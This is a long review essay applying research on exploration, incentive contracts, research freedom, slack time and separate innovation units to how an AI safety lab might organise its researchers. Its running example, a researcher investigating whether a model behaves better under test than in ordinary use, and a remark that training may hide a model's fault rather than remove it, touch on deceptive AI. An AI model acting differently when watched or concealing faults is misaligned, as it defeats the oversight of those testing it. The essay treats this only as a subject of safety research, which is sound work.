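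Hiring can provide some of the benefit of slow conformity. When members conformed quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, even though recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. Turnover mattered most when the world kept changing. When each fact had a 2 percent chance of flipping each period, an organisation with no turnover eventually did no better than guessing, while one that replaced about a tenth of its members each period stayed moderately accurate. The benefit depends on recruits not already sharing the code, so a safety lab that hires mainly from a small community with settled views on which risks matter would gain much less. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extends the simulation to include experimentation by members, which helps a great deal if it is not excessive.

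March knows the 30 facts in his simulation, so he can identify the members who are closer to the truth and let the code learn from them. In a real lab, nobody knows the answer to a question such as whether a model hides its aims, so leaders have to decide whom to believe based on seniority, past results or persuasiveness in meetings. If they tend to discount people whose findings would delay a launch, slow conformity will preserve diverse opinions that the lab never uses.

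How much variety a lab needs also depends on whether it is trying to come first or avoid coming last. In a separate model of competition, March treats each organisation's performance as a random draw. When many organisations compete and only first place matters, a wider spread of results can be worth more than a higher average. March suggests that several independent projects may therefore beat one coordinated project in a race to be first, even if their average result is worse. An organisation trying to avoid last place is better served by a narrow spread.

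Both situations occur inside a safety lab. A search for a way to read a model's aims from its internal activity needs only one success, so letting ten researchers try ten different approaches may work well. In testing before a release, the weakest test may determine whether a dangerous ability goes undetected, so the lab has more reason to assign the work and insist on a common standard.

### Paying for late success

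*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how a manager should pay a worker who decides how much to explore, a choice the members in March's model don't have. In each of two periods, she can use a known method, try a new one or do no real work, and she then either succeeds or fails. The manager sees the result but not what she did.

Take a known method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it succeeds only 10 percent of the time. On a first try its chance of success is

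(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.42,

which is worse than the known method. But the first try also provides information. After a success, the probability that the new method is good rises from 40 to 86 percent, and its chance of working again rises to 79 percent, so the researcher keeps it. After a failure she goes back to the known method. Her expected number of successes over the two periods is

0.42 + (0.42 × 0.786) + (0.58 × 0.5) = 1.04.

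Using the known method twice gives 1.00 expected successes. The benefit of exploring comes entirely in the second period, when the researcher can expect 0.62 successes instead of 0.50. In the first period she does worse, and a manager who reviewed her work then would have reason to think she had made a mistake.

Write *p* for the known method's success rate, *q* for the new method's rate on a first try and *q*ₛ for its rate once it has succeeded. Exploring gives at least as many expected successes when

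*q* ≥ *p* / (1 + *q*ₛ − *p*).

In the example the right-hand side is 0.389, so 0.42 is high enough. Without the information from the first try, the new method would have to match the known method's 0.50. The difference, 0.111, is the most the researcher should give up in the first period to learn.

Exploring is worth more if other people can use what she learns. Suppose one researcher in a team of ten tries the new method, and all ten adopt it if it works. The team still gives up only 0.08 expected successes in the first period, but its expected gain over the two periods is 1.12 instead of 0.04. A researcher whose manager judges her only on her own results would ignore nearly all of that gain.

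Pay can make exploring more or less attractive. Suppose that each method costs the researcher one unit of effort per period, and that someone who does no real work still succeeds one time in five. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest contract for each purpose, in units of effort cost:

| Results in periods 1 and 2 | Total pay that keeps her on the known method | Total pay that gets her to explore |
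|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Success, failure | 5.0 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0 |

The contracts differ most for a researcher who succeeds early and then fails. She earns 5.0 under the contract for the known method and nothing under the contract for exploring. An early success is more likely with the known method, so a bonus for it encourages her to play safe. Two successes in a row are more likely with the new method (33 percent against 25), so the contract for exploring puts most of the reward on that outcome. When a new method is so risky that an early failure is better evidence of exploration than an early success, the cheapest contract pays for the failure itself. The new method in this example is less risky, so the contract only needs to tolerate an early failure.

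Rewarding success does not by itself discourage exploration. If the manager paid 3.3 units for every success, early or late, the researcher would still explore, because 1.04 successes are worth more to her than 1.00. This would cost the manager about 3.5 units on average, compared with 2.9 under the best contract. A short horizon, however, discourages exploration. If the manager dismissed anyone whose first attempt failed, both plans would produce 0.75 expected successes, and a researcher who also valued keeping her job would prefer the known method. Dismissal is useful in the model because it discourages people from doing no work at all, but it can also end good projects. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) finds that when a manager can observe neither ability nor effort, the most profitable contract typically leads less able workers to stop experimenting too soon.

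The manager also has to commit in advance to paying for later results, and the researcher has to believe that promise. In the example, no series of one-period contracts would get her to explore unless the new method took over 7 percent less effort than the known one. A first-period bonus large enough to stop her idling also makes the known method more attractive, because that method succeeds more often.

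Manso notes that companies can write such commitments into executives' contracts through severance pay and stock options that can be exercised only after several years. For ordinary employees, there may be no verifiable measure of long-term performance, so the promise often depends on the company's culture and reputation. He cites 3M as an example. Employees have little reason to believe the promise if performance reviews contradict it, as one Google engineer complained they did with 20 percent time.

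Even a company that asks for failures may not get them. Manso cites a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches with money from a central fund. Its target failure rate was 30 percent, but only 10 percent of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Senior executives considered raising the target to 40 percent. A safety lab could set a similar target for speculative projects, but its researchers would also have to believe that missing ordinary goals would not count against them.

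Economists have since tested this pattern of pay in laboratory experiments. Those experiments had clear scores, so they cannot show whether a safety lab can tell success from failure. The researcher in the model sees that an attempt has failed and switches back, but in safety research, a training method may appear to have removed a fault that it has only hidden.

If one in five failures of the new method in the example looks like a success, the researcher sometimes keeps a bad method into the second period, and the expected total falls from 1.04 to 1.00. This eliminates the advantage of exploring, even though she has as much freedom as before and the new method is just as promising. A lab in this position may gain more from better tests than from more free time.

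### Freedom early, direction late

In Manso's model, the researcher dislikes effort but has no wish to choose her own problems. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) assumes that scientists value control over their work enough to accept lower pay for it. The paper then derives when a line of research should move from universities, where scientists choose their projects, to companies, where managers choose for them. The same calculation applies inside a lab that can either let researchers choose or assign them projects.

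A line of research has several stages and pays off only if all of them succeed. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which completes the stage with probability *p*, or an alternative one, which cannot complete it. After seeing the problem, she prefers the practical approach with probability α. If she is free to choose, she follows her preference and accepts a wage of *R*. A manager can instead insist on the practical approach, but she then suffers a disutility of *z* whenever she prefers the alternative. This happens with probability 1 − α, so she asks for *R* + (1 − α)*z* to take a directed job.

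Let Π be the value of completing the current stage. Direction is better when

*p*Π − *R* − (1 − α)*z* > α*p*Π − *R*,

which simplifies to

*p*Π > *z*.

The probability α drops out because direction matters only when the scientist would not have chosen the practical approach herself. In that case, direction adds *p*Π in expected value but causes her discomfort *z*, for which the employer must compensate her.

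Completing an early stage is worth less than completing a late one, because the remaining stages still cost money and may fail. The inequality therefore favours freedom at the start and direction near the end, never the reverse. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a ten-stage project for a drug worth $10 billion. If the first stage succeeds, the other nine might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, making the first success worth roughly $10 million. Whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year matters at that point, but hardly matters at the last stage, when the company wants everyone working on the drug.

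A smaller example shows how freedom can make a project worth starting. A three-stage project is worth 40 if it succeeds, *p* and α are both one half, *R* is 1 and *z* is 4, so a directed scientist costs 3. Working backwards, we find that direction is better at the last stage, with an expected value of 17 against 9 for freedom, and at the middle stage, with 5.5 against 3.25. At the first stage, direction loses 0.25 while freedom gains 0.375, so a company that directed every stage would never start the project.

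Those numbers overstate the case for freedom, because they assume that directed scientists cost three times as much as free ones. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found pay differences of roughly 20 to 30 percent. A stage that would be unprofitable under direction can be profitable under freedom only if α*z* is greater than *R*. With a pay gap of 25 percent, this requires free scientists to choose the practical approach more than 80 percent of the time. In the basic version of the model, then, the savings on wages are large enough only when scientists would lose little focus if left free.

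Aghion and colleagues reply that the observed gap understates the benefit, since some scientists would refuse a directed job at any salary and so never appear in the data. That may well be true of some AI safety researchers. But the argument has a further weakness in an AI lab, where a scientist may need expensive compute as well as a salary. If each stage also requires compute costing *K*, the condition becomes α*z* > *R* + *K*, because accepting lower pay does not reduce the cost of compute. The wage argument for freedom is therefore strongest for theoretical work and small experiments, and weak for projects that need large training runs.

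A better argument for freedom comes from an extension of the model in which the alternative approach sometimes opens entirely new lines of research. Direction is then worthwhile only when *p*Π exceeds *z* plus the expected value of those new lines. A company may ignore valuable new lines because they are too far from a product to justify the wages that directed scientists demand. A safety lab that depends on unexpected discoveries should care more about opening new lines of research than about saving on salaries.

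Taking control too early can also reduce the chance that the original research succeeds. Aghion and colleagues model an eight-stage project in which scientists who choose their own work cost nothing and several can work on a stage at once. The best plan lets scientists choose during the first three stages and has a 7.8 percent chance of completing the project. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent, because directed scientists cost more and the company hires fewer of them. Assuming that free scientists cost nothing exaggerates the difference, but the effect does not depend on managers choosing the wrong approach.

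One version of the model covers the free time that 3M and Google give their researchers. Managers keep the formal right to direct their staff, but they can use it only if they spend effort learning about a project. The more a project is worth, the more effort they spend, so free time shrinks as a project approaches a payoff, even if the official policy never changes. Aghion and colleagues argue that universities can promise lasting freedom partly because their administrators do not share in the profits, whereas a company would be tempted to break such a promise.

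For a safety lab, this could mean that researchers keep their freedom as long as their work has no obvious commercial use. If a method for controlling models also improves the product, a manager who notices this has a reason to direct the research.

The inequality also depends on whose payoff Π measures. In the model, Π is the value of a future product, and the manager directs scientists toward that product. A test that stops an unsafe release may be worth a great deal to the public but have negative value to the company. A profit-seeking manager would not assign such work even at the last stage, where the model's case for direction is strongest. The conclusion that late-stage work needs direction therefore applies to safety research only if the person directing it is rewarded for finding problems.

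### Rewarding what the lab can measure

March, Manso, and Aghion and colleagues all deal with how much to explore. A lab could get that right and still drift away from safety if its researchers explored new ways to make models more capable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offer an explanation for drift that doesn't depend on how much researchers explore. They model a worker with several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others.

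They use the example of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Such pay may lead teachers to work harder, but it also gives them a reason to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests leave out. Some teachers may also manipulate the scores. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

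Now return to Ines, who suspects that her lab's newest model behaves better under test than in ordinary use. She has ten working days to divide between improving the model's benchmark scores and investigating her suspicion. Each benchmark day is worth 1 to the lab. The investigation is worth 4√*s* after *s* days, so the early days are worth the most. On a fixed salary Ines is willing to work ten days and divide them as her manager asks. The best division is six days on benchmarks and four on the investigation:

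6 + 4√4 = 14.

The manager then adds a bonus for benchmark gains. The lab has no comparable measure for the investigation, since a finding may take months to confirm and finding nothing could mean either that the model is fine or that Ines missed something. Every day she spends on the investigation now costs her a bonus, so she moves all ten days to benchmarks and works two extra days as well. The total value of her work falls from 14 to 12, before accounting for the bonus and her extra effort, but a manager who looks only at the benchmark results will think the scheme has worked, because measured output doubles from 6 to 12.

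This result holds because a worker who can move her time freely will do both tasks only if an extra day on either brings her the same reward. An extra day on the investigation earns no bonus, so the bonus for benchmarks must also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for cases where the job has no value without the unmeasured task. A fixed wage is then best even if the worker does not mind risk. In a lab, promotion, recognition and access to chips can have the same effect as a cash bonus if they are awarded for measurable gains.

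The result changes when work on one task makes the other easier for the researcher, because rewarding the measurable task can then increase work on both. Better tools for examining a model's internal activity, for example, might help Ines both raise benchmark scores and test her suspicion. In the equation for the best bonus, this help has to appear in the cost of her effort, and it is not enough for safety and capability to be more valuable to the lab in combination. A company may therefore sincerely want a model that is both capable and safe, and still reward its researchers in a way that makes them neglect safety.

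Besides a fixed wage, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider forbidding competing activities. In their model, an employer should do this more strictly when the main job is hard to measure. This result makes free time in safety research harder to defend. Workers should have the most freedom to pursue private projects when they are strongly rewarded for a well-measured main job, as salespeople on commission are. A safety researcher whose findings are hard to score would get a fixed salary and strict limits on product work.

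Another remedy is to divide the tasks between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that even if two workers are identical, it is better to give one the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak rewards. For a safety lab, this suggests a separate safety team with its own standards for pay and promotion, similar to the structural separation examined in studies of organisational ambidexterity. But the result assumes that managers can split up tasks as they like, which Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge is an exaggeration. A lab cannot give the safety work to someone else if the same training run makes a model both more obedient and more useful.

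Hellmann and Thiele (2011), in *Incentives and Innovation*, apply similar reasoning to employees who choose between assigned tasks and innovations that only they have noticed. The company rewards assigned tasks according to a performance measure and bargains over an innovation afterwards. When an innovation is useful mainly to that company, the company weakens the rewards for assigned work to encourage innovation, but employees still innovate too little. Knowledge of a flaw in a lab's unreleased model is an extreme case because it is hard to use elsewhere. By this logic, researchers who find such flaws have little bargaining power, which gives them little reason to look for them.

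The model assumes that researchers respond to rewards and do not otherwise care which task they do. This is probably its weakest point in a safety lab, since many people take these jobs because they are worried about AI. Suppose that Ines values the investigation half as much as the lab does. With a bonus of 0.5 per benchmark day, she would spend four days on the investigation, which is the best amount. With a bonus of 1, she would spend only one. Her convictions reduce the bonus's effect on how she spends her time, and may even make a modest bonus useful, but a large enough bonus would still draw her away from the investigation.

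Free time does not change this calculation. If the lab lets Ines use two of her ten days as she likes but still counts benchmark gains from those days toward her bonus, she earns the most by spending them on benchmarks. Unless she has strong convictions, she will choose the work her manager would have assigned. To get a different result, the lab has to either change what she earns for those days, for example by excluding benchmark gains from her performance review, or reserve some of her time for safety and check that she uses it that way.

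## Experiments and natural experiments on freedom, slack time and tolerance of failure

A lab that gives a researcher freedom may be giving her free hours, a choice of project, security if the project fails, or all three. Company histories cannot separate the effects of these, and formal models only predict them. Experimenters can vary one at a time and assign it at random. Natural experiments, in which an outside event or a funder's rules give some people more freedom than others, can cover many more people, or more accomplished ones, but they leave more doubt about the cause.

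### Security after early failure: the lemonade stand

In Manso's model, a worker explores if early failure costs her little and late success pays well. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this prediction by having people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, a player chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content, then saw the profit. Everyone began with a letter from a previous manager, who recommended selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district but had never tried another location.

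That strategy worked fairly well. The best one was to sell sweet, cheap, pink lemonade by the school, but a player who moved there and changed little else earned less than before, so exploring usually reduced profits at first. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned players to five pay schemes, with 46 to 51 people in each of the first three groups and over 70 in each of the last two. They measured profits in laboratory francs worth one cent each.

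| Pay scheme | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Players at the school in the final period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 82% | 80% | 111 |
| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are low | 47% | 45% | not compared |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 59% | 65% | not compared |

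All players were equally free to move the stand. Those who earned a share of all profits moved it less than those whose early results did not count toward their pay, and were half as likely to finish at the school. Freedom therefore led to little exploration when a bad first try reduced a player's pay.

Players on a fixed wage could also fail without losing money, but they had less reason to learn from their failures. Only 55 percent kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82 percent of those paid for later results. Fixed-wage players also kept varying their choices in the second half of the game, when there was little time left to benefit. Players paid only for later results could fail early without losing money and still had a reason to work. They produced the highest profits, even though they took home less on average than players in the other two groups.

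The threat of ending the game removed most of this benefit. Players had to make 800 francs in the first ten periods to keep playing. They could do that without leaving the business district, and many stayed there. A payment of 250 francs to anyone whose game ended early seemed to restore some of the exploration, but the final-period percentages leave out those players. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after ten periods, the threat still clearly did harm, but the benefit of the payment could have been due to chance. Their evidence against dismissing people early is therefore stronger than their evidence for severance pay.

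A player who earns nothing for the first ten periods may guess that the experimenter wants her to explore, so the pay scheme itself could act as a hint. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 players both profit-sharing schemes and had each player roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those paid only for later results, 69 percent ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of those paid throughout.

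Their second experiment shows when tolerating failure is not worthwhile. Thirty people played a two-period game about prospecting for gold. One mountain paid out half the time. The other paid out either every time or never, and players usually knew the chance that it paid out every time. When that chance was 35 percent, 24 of the 30 players tried that mountain first if only the second period counted toward their pay, compared with nine if both periods counted. The manager's expected profit was also slightly higher when only the second period counted, at 91 units instead of 87.

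When the chance was only 5 percent, ignoring first-period results reduced the manager's profit from 76 to 59. More than half of the players did nothing in the first period because working would have earned them nothing. Tolerating failure benefited the manager only when the new option was worth trying.

These sessions lasted about an hour, and players earned between $24 and $33 on average. They also got an accurate score after every attempt, which safety researchers often lack. But many safety researchers care about their subject, so a fixed salary may lead to less idleness among them than among the players. Players in the fixed-wage group tended to record either everything or nothing. Of those who made more effort, 65 percent ended at the school, compared with 47 percent of the rest, though the group was so small that the gap could be chance.

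Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other universities have registered a repeat of the three main conditions, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, planned for March 2025 to April 2026. Success would make the original result more secure, but the study uses the same short task.

In a related field experiment with a large life sciences company, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*, varied the size of the reward for the best idea without changing freedom or security. They compared two contests with the same total prize money. A single prize for the winner produced significantly more novel innovations than prizes shared among the ten best entries, and teams responded more strongly than individuals. Large rewards for success can therefore encourage novelty, as Manso's model suggests, but the judges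 have to be able to recognise the best entry.

### Long and forgiving funding: the Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work and strongly advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly without strong results in time. The method worked, the reviewers admitted they were glad he had ignored them, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

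Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and then ask whether scientists take such risks more often when failure would not end their funding. On its own, the story suffers from survivorship bias, like that of the Post-it Note, so they compared two groups of accomplished biologists who worked under different rules.

A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a project with defined results. Review panels often want substantial preliminary evidence before they approve a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, funds people rather than projects. It typically appoints investigators for five years and lets them change direction. If it does not renew an appointment, it funds the laboratory for two more years.

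The institute's first review is lenient in practice as well as on paper. About 15 percent of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, compared with 28 percent of those who reached the second. Publishing more papers, or more heavily cited ones, improved an investigator's chances at the second review but made no clear difference at the first. Azoulay told MIT News that this leniency matters because "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

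The study covers 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute picks people who are already doing unusually well, so Azoulay and colleagues drew their comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes rather than from average biologists. These prizes are small, so most winners still needed NIH grants.

They then estimated each scientist's probability, *p*, of becoming a Howard Hughes investigator, based on gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory, past funding and earlier high-impact papers. In one of their methods, each prize winner counts in the comparison with weight

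*p* / (1 − *p*).

A prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. The researchers dropped four investigators whose records were too strong for anyone to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. Their preferred method applies similar weights to the change in each scientist's output after the appointment date, so any fixed difference in talent cancels out.

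By this method, appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent. The effect was larger for influential work. The number of papers among the most-cited 5 percent for their year rose by 55 percent, and the number among the top 1 percent nearly doubled.

Howard Hughes investigators also published 35 percent more flops than comparable prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues, who counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment date, take this as a sign of riskier projects. But the investigators also published about 39 percent more papers overall, which suggests that the proportion of flops barely changed while the proportion of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about 40 percent. This comparison is rough because the estimates for flops and total papers come from different methods.

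The topics of the papers are better evidence of exploration. After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators' papers shared about 10 percent fewer subject keywords with their earlier work than the prize winners' papers shared with theirs. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' papers. NIH panels gave their grant applications worse scores, which could mean that the panels disliked unconventional proposals, or that people with secure funding put less effort into their applications.

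The main doubt is about selection, because the institute's panel looks for promise and may be good at spotting scientists who are about to do something new even without its money. Azoulay and colleagues had no information on the candidates the panel narrowly rejected, who would have made the best comparison. They did find that the two groups' output followed similar paths before appointment. Universities also nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists cannot simply apply. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that neither fact rules out selection by a perceptive panel.

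Even if the appointment did cause the improvement, the study supports the whole package and doesn't show which part a lab should copy, because investigators received security, choice of project, expert feedback, prestige and a generous budget together. They did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Their laboratories also seem to have attracted better trainees. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the far larger control group trained 90.

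The people in this study resemble senior AI safety researchers more closely than those in any other study discussed here. The investigators and the weighted control group produced similar results for about three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A lab that gave its best people this kind of freedom and reviewed the results after two years might well cancel a scheme that was working.

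### Choice of project and choice of teammates

Howard Hughes investigators choose both their questions and the people in their labs. Boss, Dahlander and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, separated these two freedoms in a field experiment with 939 engineering students at a German university. In a compulsory business course, the students spent 11 weeks in teams of about three, developing a proposal for a new company. They did not know they were in an experiment.

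Boss and colleagues randomly divided the students into four groups. One group chose their teammates but received an idea at random from a list of 15. Another chose their ideas but worked with random teammates. The third chose both, and the fourth chose neither. Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the 310 proposals without seeing the students' names. Three judges scored each proposal for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and divided an imaginary $1 million among the proposals they had read.

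Teams that chose only their teammates scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher overall than teams that chose neither their teammates nor their idea, and teams that chose only their idea scored 0.40 higher. Teams that chose both scored only 0.10 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no benefit and well below the roughly 0.60 expected if the two benefits had added up. On average, each judge put $14,103 into a proposal from a team that had chosen neither, $31,092 if the team had chosen only its idea, and $20,399 if it had chosen both.

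The benefit of choosing an idea is better supported than the benefit of choosing teammates, which depends heavily on adjustments to the scores. The overall scores are adjusted for differences between judges, course instructors and student cohorts, and for the order in which judges read the proposals. In the raw averages, teams that chose their idea were still 0.27 standard deviations ahead, but teams that chose their teammates were only 0.05 ahead.

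Online raters compared short descriptions of 15 chosen ideas with the 15 assigned ones and found no significant difference in quality, so the advantage must have come largely from what teams did with their ideas. A better fit with the members' interests and skills explained about 13 percent of the advantage. Boss and colleagues suspect that extra motivation accounts for some of the rest, but they could not measure it well.

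The study first examined whether the make-up of the teams explained the poor result with both freedoms. Students tended to pick people they already knew, and self-chosen teams varied less in gender, field of study and time at the university, but this similarity did not explain the lower scores.

The teams' confidence is a more promising clue. Students who chose both their idea and their teammates rated their project's chance of success 14 percentage points higher than students who chose neither, while the judges rated it only 2 points higher, which could be chance. When teams chose only their idea, the judges rated their chances 9 points higher than those of teams that chose neither, but the students were no more confident. Friends who work on their own idea may reassure each other too early and stop looking for its faults.

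This explanation is plausible but unproven. The students rated their chances at the end of the course, so the survey cannot show whether overconfidence caused the weaker proposals. The overconfident teams also attended class as often as the others, which is some evidence that they didn't stop trying. Their members were less likely to leave, so they may simply have enjoyed working together.

If overconfidence is the cause, it matters more in safety research than in a business course, because a team that overlooks faults in its own safety test may tell a lab that a dangerous model is harmless. The experiment suggests a simple precaution. If Ines chooses to study whether a model behaves better when it is being tested, her lab could leave the question to her but assign a colleague she would not have picked, preferably someone who doubts her hunch.

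The results are weaker evidence on whether managers should choose the problems. Boss and colleagues compared choice with a random draw, but research directors don't normally assign projects at random. They may know who has the right skills, which questions the field has neglected and what another team tried last year. A good director could do better than a random draw and perhaps better than free choice. The students were also beginners who had only minutes to find a team, while experienced researchers may already know which colleagues will challenge them.

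Students in the study who chose their own idea had to pick something that solved a problem or added value, could reach a market and would earn revenue. The benefit of choice appeared within those limits. A safety lab that wants both freedom and a fixed purpose could similarly let researchers choose any question that meets a written definition of safety work, though how well this worked would depend on the judgment of the person applying the definition.

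### Free hours: university breaks and crowdfunding

A researcher may have a good question and permission to pursue it but lack the time. In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018) used university holidays to estimate what people do with extra hours. They collected 165,410 projects that Americans posted between 2009 and 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where the public can fund inventions, films and other creative work. They compared the number of new projects in each city when a leading local university was on holiday and when it was teaching.

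Their model explains why free time might produce both better and worse projects. The value of a project is the quality of the idea, *q*, multiplied by the effort that goes into it. Let *c* represent how costly time is and *ē* the least effort that a launch requires. An idea is then worth launching if

*q* ≥ *cē* / 2.

If a holiday halves the value of people's time in other uses, an idea needs to be only half as good to be worth launching, so people launch weaker ideas. But they can also put more work into their good ideas, and teams can meet more easily, so the average project could become better or worse.

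During a typical holiday week, people in a university city launched 0.024 more projects than they otherwise would have. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as an increase of 45 percent, because the average city launched 0.052 projects a week. But that average includes thousands of places without a leading university, where people launched very few projects. In the cities and weeks with a holiday, the average was 0.396. The increase is only about 6 percent of what those cities would otherwise have launched.

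The evidence that free time caused this increase is good. Holidays at top engineering schools increased technology projects but not art projects, and holidays at art and design schools did the reverse. The effect appeared only in areas with many students. Launches also rose when snow unexpectedly closed universities. Projects already under way did not attract more money during holidays, so the increase probably did not come from students having more time to browse and donate.

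Project quality varied more in holiday weeks, with more projects raising very little money, more raising a great deal, and fewer in between. Projects launched in those weeks were also more complex and more often involved teams with varied skills. When Kickstarter tightened its rules for two project categories, the share of valuable and team projects launched during holidays rose in those categories. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that free time works best with some screening, and that people benefit from being free at the same time.

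This suggests that a lab could clear the same week for everyone instead of offering 20 percent time. If each researcher takes a different afternoon, someone who needs a colleague's expertise may never find that colleague free. Screening is harder to copy, because Kickstarter could demand more from every project, but a safety lab would have to avoid screening out questions that look unpromising or awkward for the company.

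It is also unclear whether free hours helped people have ideas or just finish them. In an earlier version of the study, Agrawal and colleagues argued that much of the benefit came from time for mundane tasks such as planning, administration and promotion. The effect of snow days fits this account, since one day off is enough to finish a fundraising page but rarely to invent a product. If the same is true in an AI lab, giving researchers AI agents to do routine work might provide some of the benefit of a free day, as long as the lab also pays for the compute.

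Most of these projects came from outside any company, and the people behind them could keep what they made. Few had a manager who would later ask why they had spent a week on something else. The study therefore probably overstates how much the same hours would help an employee whose performance review doesn't count them.

### Outcomes that none of these studies measured

None of these studies measured whether research stayed on a public-interest goal. Ederer and Manso measured profits, and Boss and colleagues used investors' opinions. Azoulay and colleagues counted citations and changes of topic, while Agrawal and colleagues counted projects and the money they raised. Safety research that drifted toward capabilities could still score well on most of these measures.

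The Howard Hughes study, for example, counts a change in a biologist's keywords as evidence of exploration, which is reasonable when any important discovery is welcome. If Ines drifted into work on instruction-following during five years of secure funding, her keywords would change, a wider range of people would cite her, and she might well write the most influential paper of her career. By Azoulay and colleagues' measures this would be a success, even though her lab would have lost a safety researcher.

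The studies also provide little evidence about rigour. A lemonade seller who discovers that the old manager's advice was poor earns more money, and nobody has a reason to hide the discovery. In a safety lab, protecting a researcher from dismissal after a failed experiment might make her bolder, but that is different from protecting her when an experiment succeeds and embarrasses her employer.

An AI lab could test some of this directly. It could draw lots to decide which safety researchers get protected time, then ask outsiders who do not know the result of the draw to judge whether each project served safety or capabilities. The obstacle is the number of people. Suppose that a lab split 60 researchers into two equal groups and that free choice improved their work by 0.40 standard deviations, as choosing an idea did for the German students. The difference between the groups would have a standard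 error of

√(2/30) ≈ 0.26,

so the experiment would detect the improvement only about one time in three. Each researcher could instead spend some time under both arrangements, which is how Ederer and Manso got clear results from 30 gold prospectors. But the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, and few AI labs would wait that long before switching their researchers over.

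## Surveys, company data and meta-analyses on exploration and exploitation

Although a lab can randomly assign its researchers to different conditions, nobody can randomly assign whole companies to different structures, so management researchers have surveyed companies, interviewed their managers and counted their patents. Their studies cover tens of thousands of organisations, far more than any experiment could.

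### Two designs for ambidexterity

Organisational ambidexterity is the ability to explore and exploit at the same time. *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* (Gibson and Birkinshaw, 2002) describes two basic ways to achieve it. In structural separation, one unit gets the most out of the existing product while another develops something new. In contextual ambidexterity, the same unit does both, and individuals decide how to divide their time.

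Employee free time, such as 3M's 15 percent rule, is a cautious form of contextual ambidexterity, because the company fixes the share of time in advance. In the full form the company sets no share, and a salesperson might decide each day whether to work toward this quarter's quota or court a new customer with slightly different needs.

Separate units for exploration and exploitation duplicate work and lose touch with each other, and the people who run the old business for its cash can become demoralised. When everyone does both, roles become vague and urgent work usually crowds out exploration. Gibson and Birkinshaw still expected this shared design to last longer, because it helps the whole organisation adapt rather than just one unit.

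Neither design determines how much autonomy a researcher has. Suppose Ines's lab moves her to a separate unit whose director orders three years of work on whether models behave differently when they are being tested. She would have plenty of time and protection, but she could not choose her problem. If she stayed in a product team with the right to divide her own week, she could choose the problem, but work on the next launch might take up every Friday she had set aside for it.

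### Separate units with senior backing

The best-known evidence for structural separation comes from *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004). O'Reilly and Tushman studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries and sorted the attempts by organizational structure.

| Structure | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ordinary departments and management hierarchy | 7 | 25% |
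| Cross-functional team, inside the organisation but outside the hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent team, outside both | 4 | None |
| Separate unit whose leader belongs to the senior hierarchy | 15 | Over 90% |

In almost every case with a separate unit and senior backing, the existing business also held steady or improved. These units lost their advantage over ordinary departments when the innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly.

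The percentages must be approximate, since a quarter of seven is not a whole number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. The cause is less clear. Executives may give a separate unit and representation in senior management to ideas they already expect to succeed. The successful structure also combines separation with senior support, and the effect of each is hard to isolate. Both kinds of team that always failed lacked a place in the hierarchy, and only the seven projects in ordinary departments had that place without separation.

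Some companies changed structure partway through. Seven of the eight projects that moved to a separate, senior-backed unit improved substantially, but companies tend to reorganise projects that are doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Two of the three projects that moved the other way got much worse. That result is harder to explain by natural recovery, but it rests on very few cases.

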